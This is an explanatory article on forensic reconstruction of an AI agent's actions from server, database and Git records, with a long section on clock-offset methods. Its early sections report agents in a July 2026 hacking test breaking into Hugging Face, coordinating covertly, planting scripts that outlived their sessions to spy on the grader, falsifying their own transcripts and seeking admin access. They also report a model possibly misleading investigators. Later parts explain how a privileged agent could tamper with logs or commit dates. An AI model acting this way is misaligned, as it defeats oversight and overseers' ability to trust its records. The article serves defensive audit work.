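# Reconstructing what an AI agent did from records it did not control

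## What an agent's own trace leaves out, and who else keeps a record

An AI agent is an AI model running in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, receives the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, search the web and move money. When an agent deletes the wrong data or pays the wrong person, somebody has to work out what it did. The obvious place to start is the agent's trace, also called a transcript, which is the record its own software keeps of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results.

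An agent's own trace is often incomplete and occasionally false. When it is, investigators turn to environment-side records, the records kept by the systems the agent acted on, such as a web server's access log, a database's log of changes, or a payment company's ledger. Reconstructing an agent's actions from these records is a branch of digital forensics, and most of its methods are older than AI agents.

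### How an agent runs, and where the trace goes

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions, the current folder and the user's request, and sends it over the internet to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command, a query or some other operation. The harness runs the operation, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds. Each tool call has an identifier, which the harness also puts on the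 output so that anyone reading later can match the two.

This loop produces the trace with almost no extra work, since the growing prompt is already a list of requests and results. But a line reading "refund succeeded" means only that the refund tool returned those words, because the harness did not check a bank account to see whether the money arrived.

Where the trace is stored depends on the system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes it to text files in a folder on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, these files hold whatever passes through a tool, including file contents and command output. Only the operating system's file permissions protect them, and the program deletes them after 30 days by default. A command that the agent runs under the user's account normally has the user's rights over these files, unless a sandbox (an isolated environment for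 running the agent's code) prevents this. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a different design for agents the company hosts. Its session log is append-only, meaning software can add entries but not remove them, and is stored outside both the harness and the sandbox.

### How a trace fails

Much of what an investigator would want never enters the trace. One setting stops Claude Code from writing transcripts at all. Many companies rely instead on telemetry, a stream of events that the agent exports to a central monitoring system. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that Claude Code's telemetry is opt-in and leaves out prompts and tool arguments unless someone switches them on. Once telemetry is on, a security team using the default settings could see that a tool ran, how long it took and whether it succeeded, but not what the agent told it to do. Such defaults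 are reasonable, because a full trace would include any password that a command printed.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an action that appears in the record and one that an auditor can recover from it. If a log entry shows that an agent queried a database but leaves out the query and the rows it returned, the action appears in the record but cannot be recovered. In the paper's other example, the log shows an agent reading customer records and then sending an email. It omits that a policy check blocked the first version, that the agent reworded it and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Both logged actions are accurate, but the auditor cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent tried to get round the rules. The paper argues that current tools tend not to record retries, fallbacks and approvals.

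They also prove a small proposition, which they call "not a deep result". If the log format has no field for approvals, and no other entry supplies that information, an auditor checking a rule such as "refunds need prior approval" can only reach the verdict "undecidable", not "complied" or "violated". This remains true even if the log records ten times as many events in the same format.

Crashes and resets erase activity that the software did record. An early version of Anthropic's hosted agents kept the harness, the sandbox and the session log in one container (a self-contained software environment that a server can start and discard), so when the container failed, the session was lost. Records were lost on a larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’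 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts on OpenAI's premises. Most appeared to lack a small part of the agent's activity, and an unknown share seemed to stop early. By a separate estimate, container resets had wiped around 3 to 4 percent of what these agents did after they discovered the message board they used to coordinate.

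This kind of gap can be hard to notice. Nian and colleagues point out that measuring how much of a run the log covers does not by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but consider the problem unsolved.

Long runs also lose material because a model can take in only so much text at once. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with something shorter, a step engineers call compaction. Early versions of Codex had the model write a summary and continued from that. Bolin explains that the current version calls a special service at OpenAI, which returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that helps the model continue but that a person can't use to read what happened. Compaction need not destroy evidence, because the harness can store the full history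 elsewhere, as Anthropic's hosted design does. If nobody stored it, the original messages are gone, and an investigator with the last prompt of a long run has only a summary of the early part.

An agent can also start programs that keep running after its trace ends. The trace covers only the agent's loop, which ends when the agent submits its answer or runs out of budget. The agents in the July 2026 incident used this deliberately. Their test required them to extract a secret string, and they wanted to know how the grading software would check it. Wijk and colleagues describe agents planting "trip-wire" scripts that would post a message to the shared board when some process read the file containing the string. One such script reported the beginning of the grader's command after its agent had submitted. That agent's transcript can show it writing and launching the script, but not what the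 script did later.

Finally, malicious software or the agent itself may alter the trace. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite, whereas operating systems have long had ways to restrict who can write to a log. In the July 2026 incident, some agents falsified tool results in their own transcripts.

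### Who else was writing things down

An agent handling a customer's complaint might read a web page, mark an order as refunded in a database, issue the refund, email the customer and commit a file to a code repository, which means saving a new version of it with a note of the change. Nearly every step leaves a record with a counterparty (another organisation or person at the receiving end), or at least in a system other than the harness.

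| Step | Who else keeps a record | What it would usually contain | What the agent's credentials might do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a web page | The website's server, and any delivery network that serves copies of the site | The page address, the time and the caller's network address | Nothing, in the ordinary case |
| Updates a database row | The database server, and sometimes the cloud company hosting it | The change itself; the account behind it, if someone turned on audit logging | An administrator's account might disable logging or delete logs |
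| Issues a refund | The payment processor, then the customer's bank | The amount, the original payment, the time and the account or key | Add further refunds, but not normally erase the entry |
| Emails the customer | The sending and receiving mail services, and the customer | The message and the times at which servers handled it | Delete the sender's copy, but not the customer's |
| Commits a file | The repository, and the code host once the commit reaches it | The file's contents, with an author name and date that the committing machine supplied | Rewrite the history, given sufficient rights, but not copies other people already hold |

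The company that runs the model may also hold a record for every row. In Codex, each request to the model carries the conversation so far, so OpenAI's servers repeatedly receive the running history. This history is an imperfect backup for two reasons. First, the provider may not keep it for long, or at all. Bolin says the design partly serves customers who have chosen "zero data retention", for whom OpenAI does not keep the data. For commercial users of Claude Code, Anthropic gives a standard retention period of 30 days, with a zero-retention option for some. Second, the provider receives only the harness's account of each tool result, so its copy can expose later tampering with the local trace but cannot confirm that the refund went through.

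### Testing a record's independence

Records outside the agent's own trace can also be unreliable, as the last column of the table shows. Before relying on any record, an investigator needs to know who wrote it, whether the agent's credentials (its passwords, keys and access tokens) would have let it change the record or stop the recording, and whether somebody had copied the record to a place the agent couldn't reach.

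An agent with an administrator's password can alter a database log, even though the database produces the log, not the agent. If the database company had streamed the log to a separate account an hour earlier, that copy might be beyond the agent's reach.

The July 2026 incident is a less clear-cut example. The shared message board was a cache inside Artifactory, a software package store that OpenAI ran for its agents. The board was an environment-side record because the store, rather than the harness, wrote it. But the agents composed the entries and sometimes tried to edit or delete them, and towards the end of the period under investigation some obtained administrator access to the store. OpenAI says it took its copy on July 20, a week after that period ended. Wijk and colleagues never saw an edit or deletion succeed and thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board,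 but they could not rule it out.

The transcripts came from the agent's side, but they were harder to edit after the fact than the log files in the agent's container. Agents could edit those log files, and some did. A separate mechanism kept the transcripts that the investigators read, and changes to the container's files did not affect it.

Technical protections help with part of this. Nian and colleagues rank a log's integrity on four levels:

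- Level 0 offers no means of checking, so anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- Level 1 is append-only.
- Level 2 links the entries by hashes, short fingerprints computed from their contents, so that changing one entry breaks every later link.
- Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check the log without trusting the system that produced it.

Somebody who controls a whole hash-linked file can still change an entry and recompute every link. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore lists anchoring, which means storing the records or their fingerprints in a public log or ledger, among the defences. The same paper reports that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. Speed does not seem to be the obstacle, since Nian and colleagues measured a median delay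 of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record. Yet only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. None of the four levels addresses entries that were false when the software wrote them, or events it never recorded.

Keeping credentials away from the agent also helps protect the logs. In Anthropic's hosted design, access tokens for outside services are stored in a vault, and a separate program fetches them and makes the call, so code running in the agent's sandbox cannot read them. The agent can still ask for a harmful action, but it cannot take a token and use it to tamper with the logs.

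### What, when, who and why

Outside records are most useful for establishing what happened. For example, a payment processor's entry for a refund is close to being the refund itself, which no line in the agent's trace can be.

Server logs are usually a good source for when events happened, although each server timestamps them by its own clock. An agent's own trace can have much poorer timing information. The transcripts from the July 2026 incident had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those.

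Identifying which agent acted is harder, because the service receives only a credential, which several agents, or an agent and its owner, may share. When a separate program holds the token, as in Anthropic's vault, the service may have no way to tell which session prompted the call. Delegation adds to the problem. Nian and colleagues describe one agent passing a task to a second, which calls an outside service. If the log holds only the second agent's call, it doesn't show which agent started the task.

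Outside records rarely explain why an agent acted, and even the agent's own trace may not. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a tool history can show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient or which company policy allowed it. The mail server's records show even less about why the message was sent. To help explain an agent's actions, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log its reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

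An agent's reasoning can suggest a motive that other records don't show. From the agents' reasoning and messages, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading software worked, and less to steal answers. Hugging Face's own logs of uploads and logins could have looked much the same under either motive. The investigators also searched for agents planning to doctor their written reasoning to fool the grader and found none, which is some reason to trust the reasoning. But they left most of the search to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and roughly 5 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of that model. The investigators found its analysis often unreliable and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

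OpenAI gave them the raw reasoning. According to Bolin, a Codex user who looks for it on their own machine will find a summary of the reasoning next to an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

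## Putting events in order when clocks disagree: methods from 1978 to the 2000s

An investigator who has both an agent's trace and a server's log usually wants one timeline. The quick way to build it is to merge the two files and sort the entries by timestamp, which works only if the machines' clocks agree. Suppose a company requires approval before any refund. The approval system recorded the approval at 10:00:05 and the payment processor recorded the refund at 10:00:09, so the agent seems to have complied. If the approval system's clock was right and the processor's ran seven seconds fast, the refund went out at 10:00:02, three seconds before the approval.

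Clock offset, which engineers often call clock skew, is the difference between two clocks' readings at one moment. Clock drift is the rate at which that offset changes. Engineers developed the basic methods for handling both in order to keep networks running, and forensic researchers adapted them in the 2000s.

### Order without clocks

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to establish part of the order without looking at a clock at all. He defined a relation, "happened before", by three rules:

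- If two events occur in the same process (one running program, whose events follow one another), the earlier one happened before the later one.
- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
- If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. This means that no chain of messages runs from either one to the other, so neither could have affected the other. Concurrent events need not be simultaneous.

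Suppose an agent asks a database server to delete a row. The agent's software sends the request, the server receives it, the server deletes the row, the server replies, and the software writes the result into the trace. The three rules fix the order of these five events, whatever the clocks read. Now suppose a second agent, which has no contact with the first, deletes a row in a different database within the same minute. The two deletions are concurrent, meaning the rules don't determine which came first. Sorting a merged log by timestamp hides this, because it gives every pair of entries an order even when the evidence doesn't support one.

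Lamport also described a logical clock, a counter in each process. The process raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message it sends. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached value. If event a happened before event b, a always has the lower number. But a lower number does not prove that an event happened first, because the two events may be concurrent. Vector clocks can distinguish these cases because each process also keeps a counter for every other process. Anderson (2007), in *The meaning of “time” in a distributed system*, dates them to work by Mattern in 1989.

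Most systems that an agent acts on do not keep logical clocks for investigators, but many keep something similar. Database sequence numbers and the position of lines in a log file can show the order of events within one system, even if someone reset its clock between them.

Messages outside the logs cause trouble for all of these schemes. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The second request can get the lower number because the system doesn't count the phone call as a message. The same problem arises when an employee reads an agent's output on a screen and then changes a setting by hand. Lamport suggests that the caller could give the friend the first request's number, or the system could use physical clocks that differ by less than, roughly, the shortest time a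 message needs to get from one machine to the other.

### Measuring the offset from one request and its reply

The standard way to measure an offset over a network comes from the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks over the internet. Mills, Martin and colleagues (2010), in *Network Time Protocol Version 4*, specify the current version. One machine sends a request at t1 by its own clock. A server receives it at t2 and replies at t3, both by the server's clock, and the reply arrives at t4 by the first machine's clock. Then:

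offset = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2

delay = (t4 − t1) − (t3 − t2)

The delay is the time the two messages spent travelling, since the formula subtracts the server's working time from the round trip. In the offset formula, the first bracket, t2 − t1, equals the true offset plus the outbound travel time, and the second, t3 − t4, equals the true offset minus the return travel time. Averaging them gives the exact offset if the two travel times are equal. Otherwise, the error is half the difference between the travel times. It cannot exceed half the delay, because neither travel time can be negative.

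Suppose an agent's software sent a request at 0.000 seconds and got the reply at 0.250, and the server's log shows that the request arrived at 7.180 and the reply left at 7.230. The server's clock is ahead by an estimated (7.180 + 6.980) / 2, or 7.080 seconds. The network delay is 0.250 − 0.050, or 0.200 seconds, and the estimate could be off by up to half of that, or 0.100 seconds, in either direction.

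The investigator can now convert other server timestamps to the agent's clock. An entry that the server stamped 12.300 happened at 5.220 by the agent's clock, give or take 0.100. It must have come before something the agent did at 5.400. It may have come before or after something the agent did at 5.250, so an accurate timeline would leave those two events unordered.

The signs in the formula are easy to get wrong. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2017), a list of reported mistakes in internet standards, includes a proposal to replace t3 − t4 with t4 − t3. An editor rejected it in 2022. With the figures above, the altered formula would give 0.100 seconds, because it computes half the delay instead of the offset.

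The formulas can be used even if no machine was running NTP, because they need only four timestamps from a request and its reply, and ordinary logs sometimes contain all four. An agent's trace may record the start of a tool call slightly before the request left the machine, and the result slightly after the reply arrived. This makes the apparent delay longer and the error margin wider, but the true offset still lies within the margin. Pairing the agent's request with the wrong server entry is a much worse error, because the calculated offset will be meaningless but look just as precise.

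### Fitting drift to many requests

An offset measured between two clocks in the morning may be wrong by evening. Lamport gives one part in a million as a typical limit on the rate error of a crystal-controlled clock, or about 0.09 seconds a day. Two such clocks drifting in opposite directions at that limit would separate by about 0.17 seconds a day.

Over short periods, uncertainty about message travel time usually matters more than clock drift. Lamport proved a limit on how far apart clocks can get if machines keep exchanging timestamps and setting slow clocks forward. For two machines in direct contact, the limit is about 2κτ + ξ, where κ is the largest rate error, τ is the longest gap between messages and ξ is the largest unpredictable part of the travel time. With hourly messages, a rate error of one in a million and up to 0.1 seconds of unpredictable travel time, the limit is about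 0.107 seconds, of which drift accounts for only 0.007 seconds.

To estimate drift from logs, the investigator computes an offset for every matched request and plots it against the time of the request. If both clocks ran steadily, the points lie near a straight line:

offset at time t = starting offset + drift × t

Ordinary least squares finds the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. The slope is Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(oᵢ − ō) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)², where tᵢ and oᵢ are the time and offset of request i, and t̄ and ō are their averages. Requests with short delays should get more weight because their offsets have narrower margins of error.

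Suppose the offset in the worked case had grown from 7.080 to 7.512 seconds a day later, again with a margin of 0.100 seconds. The estimated drift is 0.432 seconds a day, or five parts in a million, and the best guess for the offset at the halfway point is 7.296 seconds. Given the margins on both measurements, the drift could be anywhere from 0.232 to 0.632 seconds a day. Matched requests from the hours in between would narrow that range. They would also help show whether the offset grew at a steady rate, which can't be determined from two measurements alone.

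A clock's error often changes irregularly, because synchronisation software keeps nudging the clock back towards the right time and an administrator can move it by an hour in one step. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Incident-response without NTP* therefore starts from the idea of estimating the bias between clocks over short, critical periods, rather than finding one formula for several months of logs. Even this proved difficult in its case, where two web servers and a firewall had all recorded visits from one suspicious address. The visits to the second web server spanned 2 minutes and 5 seconds in both its own log and the firewall's. The visits to the first spanned 11 seconds in the firewall's log but only 5 in the server's own. No single offset can reconcile those figures, and crystal drift over 11 seconds would amount to only some millionths of a second. Either a clock had jumped or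 the two logs were stamping different moments in each connection.

### Bounds from cause and effect

Sometimes only the request or only the reply left usable timestamps, but either one still limits the possible offset. A request cannot arrive before the agent sends it, so in the worked case the server's clock was at most 7.180 seconds ahead. A reply cannot arrive before the server sends it, so the clock was at least 6.980 seconds ahead. Together these limits give the range of 7.080 plus or minus 0.100 seconds, and the NTP offset is its midpoint.

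Outbound timestamps alone give the investigator only the upper limit, because a server clock running an hour slow, combined with messages that took an hour to arrive, would leave the same timestamps. When several requests are sent close together, the smallest value of t2 − t1 gives the tightest limit. Subtracting the least time a message could take, if known, lowers the limit further. If the journey needs at least 0.040 seconds, the limit falls from 7.180 to 7.140 seconds.

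A lower limit on how far the server's clock was ahead of the agent's requires information that travelled from the server to the agent. This could be a logged reply, but it could also be an order number that the server created and the agent later used. Because the server created the number before the agent used it, the server's timestamp for creating it minus the agent's timestamp for using it gives the lower limit.

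Many web logs record only one timestamp per request. If the agent sent the request before that moment and received the reply after it, the single timestamp still gives both an upper and a lower limit on the clock offset, but looser ones. In the worked case, the arrival time of 7.180 alone puts the offset between 6.930 and 7.180 seconds.

The same reasoning can place a single event whose time nobody recorded. *Hypothesis-Based Investigation of Digital Timestamps* (Willassen, 2008) describes a 2005 method by Gladyshev and Patel that places such an event between a known event that must have come before it and another that must have come after. This is useful for agent transcripts that lack times for individual actions.

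In a discussion of how early web caches should treat timestamps, Mogul (1995) suggested a cruder version, which was to discard any timestamp more than one second in the future. This check catches a fast clock on the other machine but misses a slow one, because a slow clock's timestamps look like ordinary old ones.

### What forensic researchers found about real clocks

Forensic examiners in the early 2000s had a harder problem than network engineers because they typically received a seized computer long after the events. They could learn little from its clock on the day of the seizure about how accurate it had been when the events happened. In 2002, Weil proposed using cached web pages into which the server had inserted the time. The computer had stamped each saved file by its own clock, so the average difference between the two times gave an estimate of that clock's error.

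In *A correlation method for establishing provenance of timestamps in digital evidence*, Schatz, Mohay and Clark (2006) listed common assumptions about computer clocks and found that real machines departed from them. They then automated the comparison of a computer's clock with an outside source. According to Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024), in *Was the clock correct?*, the method matched a browser's cache and history records with the logs of a Squid proxy, an intermediary server that passes on users' web requests. Schatz and his co-authors concluded that browser records could show how a computer's clock generally behaved over a period. This does not certify the time of any one event. The method also needs the proxy's logs, which may require legal access and may no longer exist.

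An examiner without a proxy log can try this by hand. Forensic Pagefile (2009) noted that the source code of Yahoo's pages included the time they were served. It suggested comparing several pages with the browser's history and averaging the differences to smooth out transmission delays. Averaging reduces the scatter but leaves in the average delay, because every page reached the computer after the server stamped it. The page with the smallest lag gives a better limit on the clock error. An agent's trace can contain similar evidence if a tool saved the headers of a web response, since these usually include the server's date and time.

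All of this relies on the outside clock being right. Buchholz and Tjaden (2007) checked this by regularly sampling the clocks of more than 8,000 web servers for over six months. About 74 percent were within 10 seconds of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The other 2,000 or so behaved in many different ways, and existing clock models explained only some of them. Synchronisation has since become a default on most systems, so the 74 percent figure is probably out of date. Vanini and colleagues call for new measurements, and cite a 2017 study which found that wrong clocks on users' machines were a major cause of security-certificate errors in Chrome.

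At the 2007 rate, an investigator who checked an agent's machine against one random web server had about a one in four chance of picking a server whose clock was wrong by more than 10 seconds. The median time from five independent servers would have been wrong by that much at most 11 percent of the time. *Timestamp analysis for quality validation of network forensic data* (2016) proposes this kind of check, using a statistical comparison of the times in web response headers from several outside servers.

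If the outside server is still running, an investigator can measure its clock directly. *Improving the measurement of system time on remote hosts* (Smith, 2010) describes taking repeated measurements now to model how the clock behaves, then using the model to form a hypothesis about the past. This seems reasonable for steady drift but would miss an adjustment someone made and later reversed.

Willassen looked for a way to test a clock without any outside source. His clock hypothesis states how far a clock was from a reference at every moment, including any adjustments. The investigator subtracts the supposed error from each timestamp, then checks whether any effect now comes before its cause and whether any timestamp is one the clock could not have shown. For instance, a clock that skipped from 2:00 to 3:00 on a spring night could not have stamped a file 2:30 that night.

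In his worked example, the hypothesis is that the computer's clock was always right. One event is timestamped February 9, 2003, but an event that depended on it is timestamped December 12, 2002. The hypothesis is therefore false, and somebody or something must have changed the clock between the two events.

Willassen calls a hypothesis that passes both tests "consistent", which is weaker than "correct". Proving it correct would require observing the clock at every moment of its history. The more causally linked timestamps a hypothesis is consistent with, the more reason there is to accept it, and a disk can contain hundreds of thousands of timestamps. Willassen's paper is purely theoretical and does not try the tests on real disks.

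Vanini and colleagues show why a few good comparisons are not enough. They use the term "time anchor" for an item that has both a local timestamp and a reliable outside one. Suppose a file's last access has a local timestamp of 10:02, and there are anchors a few minutes on either side. If the user opened the file at 15:02, when the computer's clock was five hours slow, the file would still appear between those anchors. They recommend also looking for signs that the clock was changed, such as a system log entry recording a time change, or a photograph numbered 003 with an earlier creation time than number 002.

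### Differences that look like clock error

Timestamps from an accurate clock can seem hours out if they are read in the wrong time zone. In a British case that Smith retells from a 2004 paper by Boyd and Forster, police seized a computer from a man they suspected of distributing images of child abuse. A defence expert found about 750 records of internet access with timestamps in the six hours after the seizure, and the defence accused the police of planting evidence. The computer was set to US Pacific time, eight hours behind UK winter time. The expert had extracted that setting but had not entered it in the analysis software. The defence withdrew the accusation, and the man pleaded guilty soon afterwards.

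An apparent offset close to a whole number of hours is more likely to be a time-zone error than a bad clock, though some zones differ by half or quarter hours. Measuring tools can also add errors. Smith found that clockdiff, a standard Linux program for comparing two computers' clocks, assumes the clocks are never more than 12 hours apart. When the difference is larger, it alters the result without warning, which can make a badly wrong clock look nearly right.

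Daylight saving produces errors of exactly one hour, and only for part of the year. The Leahy Center's *Windows 8 Internet Explorer History Timestamp* (2014) investigated browser history that appeared an hour too early. The testers generated browsing history on two virtual machines, one set to a winter date and one to a summer date, and read it with forensic software. The winter machine's times were correct, which supported the suspicion that daylight saving was responsible. An hour of local time also repeats when clocks go back in autumn, so a timestamp of 1:30 without a zone can refer to two moments. OSDFIR's *Let's talk about time* (2021) recommends storing times in UTC, with local time as a useful addition.

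Rounding causes smaller errors, but they matter when an agent makes several requests a second. Many logs drop fractions of a second, so "7" can mean any reading from 7.000 up to 8.000. In the worked case, that single timestamp would put the offset between 6.750 and 8.000 seconds. Suppose the agent sent a second request at 10.780 and completed it at 11.030, and the server stamped it "17". That puts the offset between 5.970 and 7.220 seconds. The offset must fall within both ranges, so the two whole-second timestamps together place it between 6.750 and 7.220 seconds, a range of less than half a second.

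A timestamp may also mark a different moment from the one the investigator assumes. Some web servers stamp a request when it arrives and others when they finish answering it. If a download took 40 seconds and the server stamped the end, comparing that timestamp with the start of the agent's tool call would make the server's clock look 40 seconds fast. Sorting the requests by duration exposes the mistake, because the apparent offset grows with duration and a real clock offset would not.

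Central log systems may also stamp an entry when it reaches them. OSDFIR notes that some systems keep both the time a machine wrote an entry and the time the central server received it, and that subtracting the first from the second gives the delivery delay. But if two different clocks produced those times, the result also includes the offset between them. If a machine's clock is a minute behind the server's, every entry from it will appear to take a minute longer to arrive than it did.

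## Database transaction logs and version-control history

Databases and code repositories record the order of their changes without relying on a clock. A database adds each change to the end of a log, and a repository stores each saved version with a reference to the one before it. Engineers designed both to protect data, which explains most of what an investigator will and won't find in them.

### Why databases keep a log

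A database holds recently changed data in memory because writing every change to its proper place on disk immediately would be slow. If the power fails, the data in memory is lost and the files on disk may contain half a change. Since at least the 1980s, database designers have handled this with write-ahead logging. The database first adds a short description of the change to a log on disk, then updates the table's files later. After a crash, it reads the log and repeats any changes missing from the files.

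Administrators also use these logs to bring an old backup forward to a chosen moment and to keep a replica (a second server with the same data) up to date. Both uses require keeping log entries longer than crash recovery does, often on another machine, so the entries may still exist when an investigator looks for them.

A database transaction log records nearly every change, because it is used to rebuild the database. It contains almost no trace of reads, because they change nothing and don't need to be repeated in a rebuild.

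### One deletion in PostgreSQL

Suppose an agent deletes customer 4812 from a table in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database.

1. The server gives the transaction a number, say 90211. A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all.
2. The server finds the row in slot 7 of page 88 of the table's file and marks it as deleted by transaction 90211. The row's contents stay on the page for now.
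3. It adds a record to the write-ahead log with the transaction number, the number of the table's file, the page and the slot. The record's position in the log, counted in bytes, is its log sequence number.
4. When the agent's software commits the transaction, the server adds a commit record with the transaction number and the time.
5. The server waits until the log has reached the disk, then reports success.

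According to its manual, PostgreSQL by default waits for a transaction's commit record to reach disk before reporting success. A successful commit in the agent's trace should therefore have a matching commit record in the log. If an administrator has turned off this wait, the server can report success before the record reaches disk, and a crash just afterwards could erase a change that the trace correctly shows as successful.

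In PostgreSQL, the log record of a deletion gives the row's location but usually not its contents. The default logging level, "replica", leaves out the deleted row's old values. A higher level, "logical", can add the row's key, or every column if the table is configured that way. At the default level, an investigator may still find the row in the table's file, where it stays until a clean-up process called vacuum removes it. The log may also contain the row, because the server normally copies a whole page there the first time the page changes after a checkpoint, the point from which crash recovery would start.

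PostgreSQL has a setting, track_commit_timestamp, that lets an administrator query the running database for the time a transaction committed. One use, according to CYBERTEC's *track_commit_timestamp*, is finding out when a row last changed. The setting was still off by default in August 2026, according to postgresqlco.nf's *track commit timestamp*, and changing it requires a restart. Turning it on after an incident does not help, because it doesn't supply times for earlier transactions. Herrera and Jelínek left it off because it slows the server down, as they explain in *Keep track of transaction commit timestamps*, the change that introduced the feature.

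PostgreSQL's write-ahead log normally includes the commit time. In *Do I understand commit timestamps correctly?*, Flack reached this conclusion from the source code and asked PostgreSQL's developers to confirm it. It is consistent with PostgreSQL's ability to restore a backup to a chosen time, which depends on those timestamps.

Finding the log is the harder problem, because PostgreSQL reuses old log files once neither crash recovery nor a replica needs them, not after a set number of days. On a busy system, this may happen the day they are written. Administrators can archive each file first, but archiving is off by default.

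### The same deletion in MySQL

In MySQL, another common database, the usual storage engine keeps a log for crash recovery, and the server keeps a separate binary log for replicas and restoring backups. The binary log is usually better evidence. It is on by default according to the manual for version 9.7, current in July 2026, but in older versions someone had to turn it on.

Readyset's *replication internals decoding the mysql binary log part 8* decodes a deletion byte by byte. The transaction begins at position 1189 in the log file. An event at 1272 links a number to the table's name, the event at 1340 contains the deleted row, and a final event marks the commit. Before each transaction, MySQL writes an event with an identifier and the commit time in microseconds.

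For each changed row, MySQL can store a "before image" with the old values and an "after image" with the new ones. A deletion has only a before image, which by default includes every column. If an administrator chooses "minimal" images to save space, a deletion may leave only the primary key, the value that identifies the row.

In an example from the MySQL manual, a decoded event is at position 400, is timestamped 15:03:08 on August 28, 2008, and contains the old values 1, "pear" and a date. It identifies the columns only by number, so an investigator also needs the table's definition from that time.

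The command behind this event deleted the row whose id was 1. A command to delete every row named "pear", or every row in the table, would have produced the same row event, because the table had only one row. The row event therefore doesn't show whether an agent wrote the wrong condition or no condition at all. MySQL can store the original query beside the row event, but that setting is off by default. After an incident such as the 2025 deletion of a customer's live database by Replit's coding agent, investigators are therefore more likely to find the command in the agent's trace and its effect in the database log.

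MySQL keeps binary logs for 30 days by default and starts a new file when the current one reaches 1 GB. It removes expired files only when the server starts or switches to a new log file, so a server with few writes may keep them longer. An agent with enough privileges can delete the logs at any time. Replicas offer some protection because, by default, each one writes the changes it receives to its own binary log, along with the original commit time.

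A privileged agent could also turn off binary logging for its own session before deleting anything. The deletion would then be missing from the binary log, but it would not reach the replicas either. Comparing a replica with the main server could therefore reveal which rows were deleted, though not when.

### What the database logs omit

The most serious gap is that these logs don't record reads. An agent could copy every customer's address and send the list elsewhere without adding an entry to MySQL's binary log or a usable one to PostgreSQL's write-ahead log. Some failed attempts are missing too. Oracle's *MySQL 8.0 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 8.0* explains that when the log records row changes, which is now the default, a deletion that matches no rows leaves no event.

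If an agent deletes rows and then cancels the transaction, PostgreSQL's log normally still contains the deletions, without a commit record, because PostgreSQL writes log records as the changes happen. MySQL writes ordinary transactions to its binary log only when they commit, so the cancelled deletion normally leaves no record there.

Neither kind of deletion record contains the name of the account that made the change. MySQL's binary log includes a thread number, which identifies a connection to the server. An example in ManKier's *mysqlbinlog*, a copy of the manual for the program that decodes these logs, has thread 3350. If the server also logged its connections, an investigator could use the thread number to find the account and the network address it connected from.

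The account may still not identify the agent, because companies often have several programs share one login, called a service account. The network address may rule out some of these programs, but not if they run on the same machine. Giving each agent its own login would avoid the problem, but a company has to do this before the incident.

### What a commit's hash fixes

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a version-control system. Each saved version, or commit, refers to a snapshot of the files and to one or more parent commits. It also contains a message, plus a name, email address and date for both an author and a committer. Git identifies each commit by a hash of all this information.

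Each commit contains its parent's hash, so someone who records the latest hash can later detect any change to the history up to that commit.

A Git commit's hash covers its dates but does not show that they are true. According to its manual, Git takes names and dates from variables on the user's machine, which an agent that can run commands can set to almost anything. The history of the Go programming language begins with a commit dated 1972, which *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (2020) takes to be a tribute to Brian Kernighan's "hello world" program. In a large collection of open-source projects, *The Empirical Commit Frequency Distribution of Open Source Projects* (2014) found impossible dates, some as late as the 22nd century, in fewer than one in a thousand cases. But this check finds only impossible dates, so it would miss a commit backdated by two hours.

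A commit's author date is meant to show when someone first made the change, and its committer date is meant to show when someone created this version of the commit. Developers often rebase their work, which recreates a series of commits on top of a newer starting point. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) shows that rebasing keeps the author date and sets the committer date to the current time. A gap between the dates therefore suggests that someone rewrote the commit, but each rebase replaces the committer date set by the previous one.

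Parent links are better evidence of the order of commits than timestamps. *Library Adoption Dynamics in Software Teams* (2020) uses these links instead of timestamps to reconstruct project histories. A commit contains its parent's hash, so the parent must have existed first. If the parent has the later date, at least one of the two dates is wrong. Commits on separate branches have no such order until someone merges them.

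### Rewriting a commit and force-pushing it

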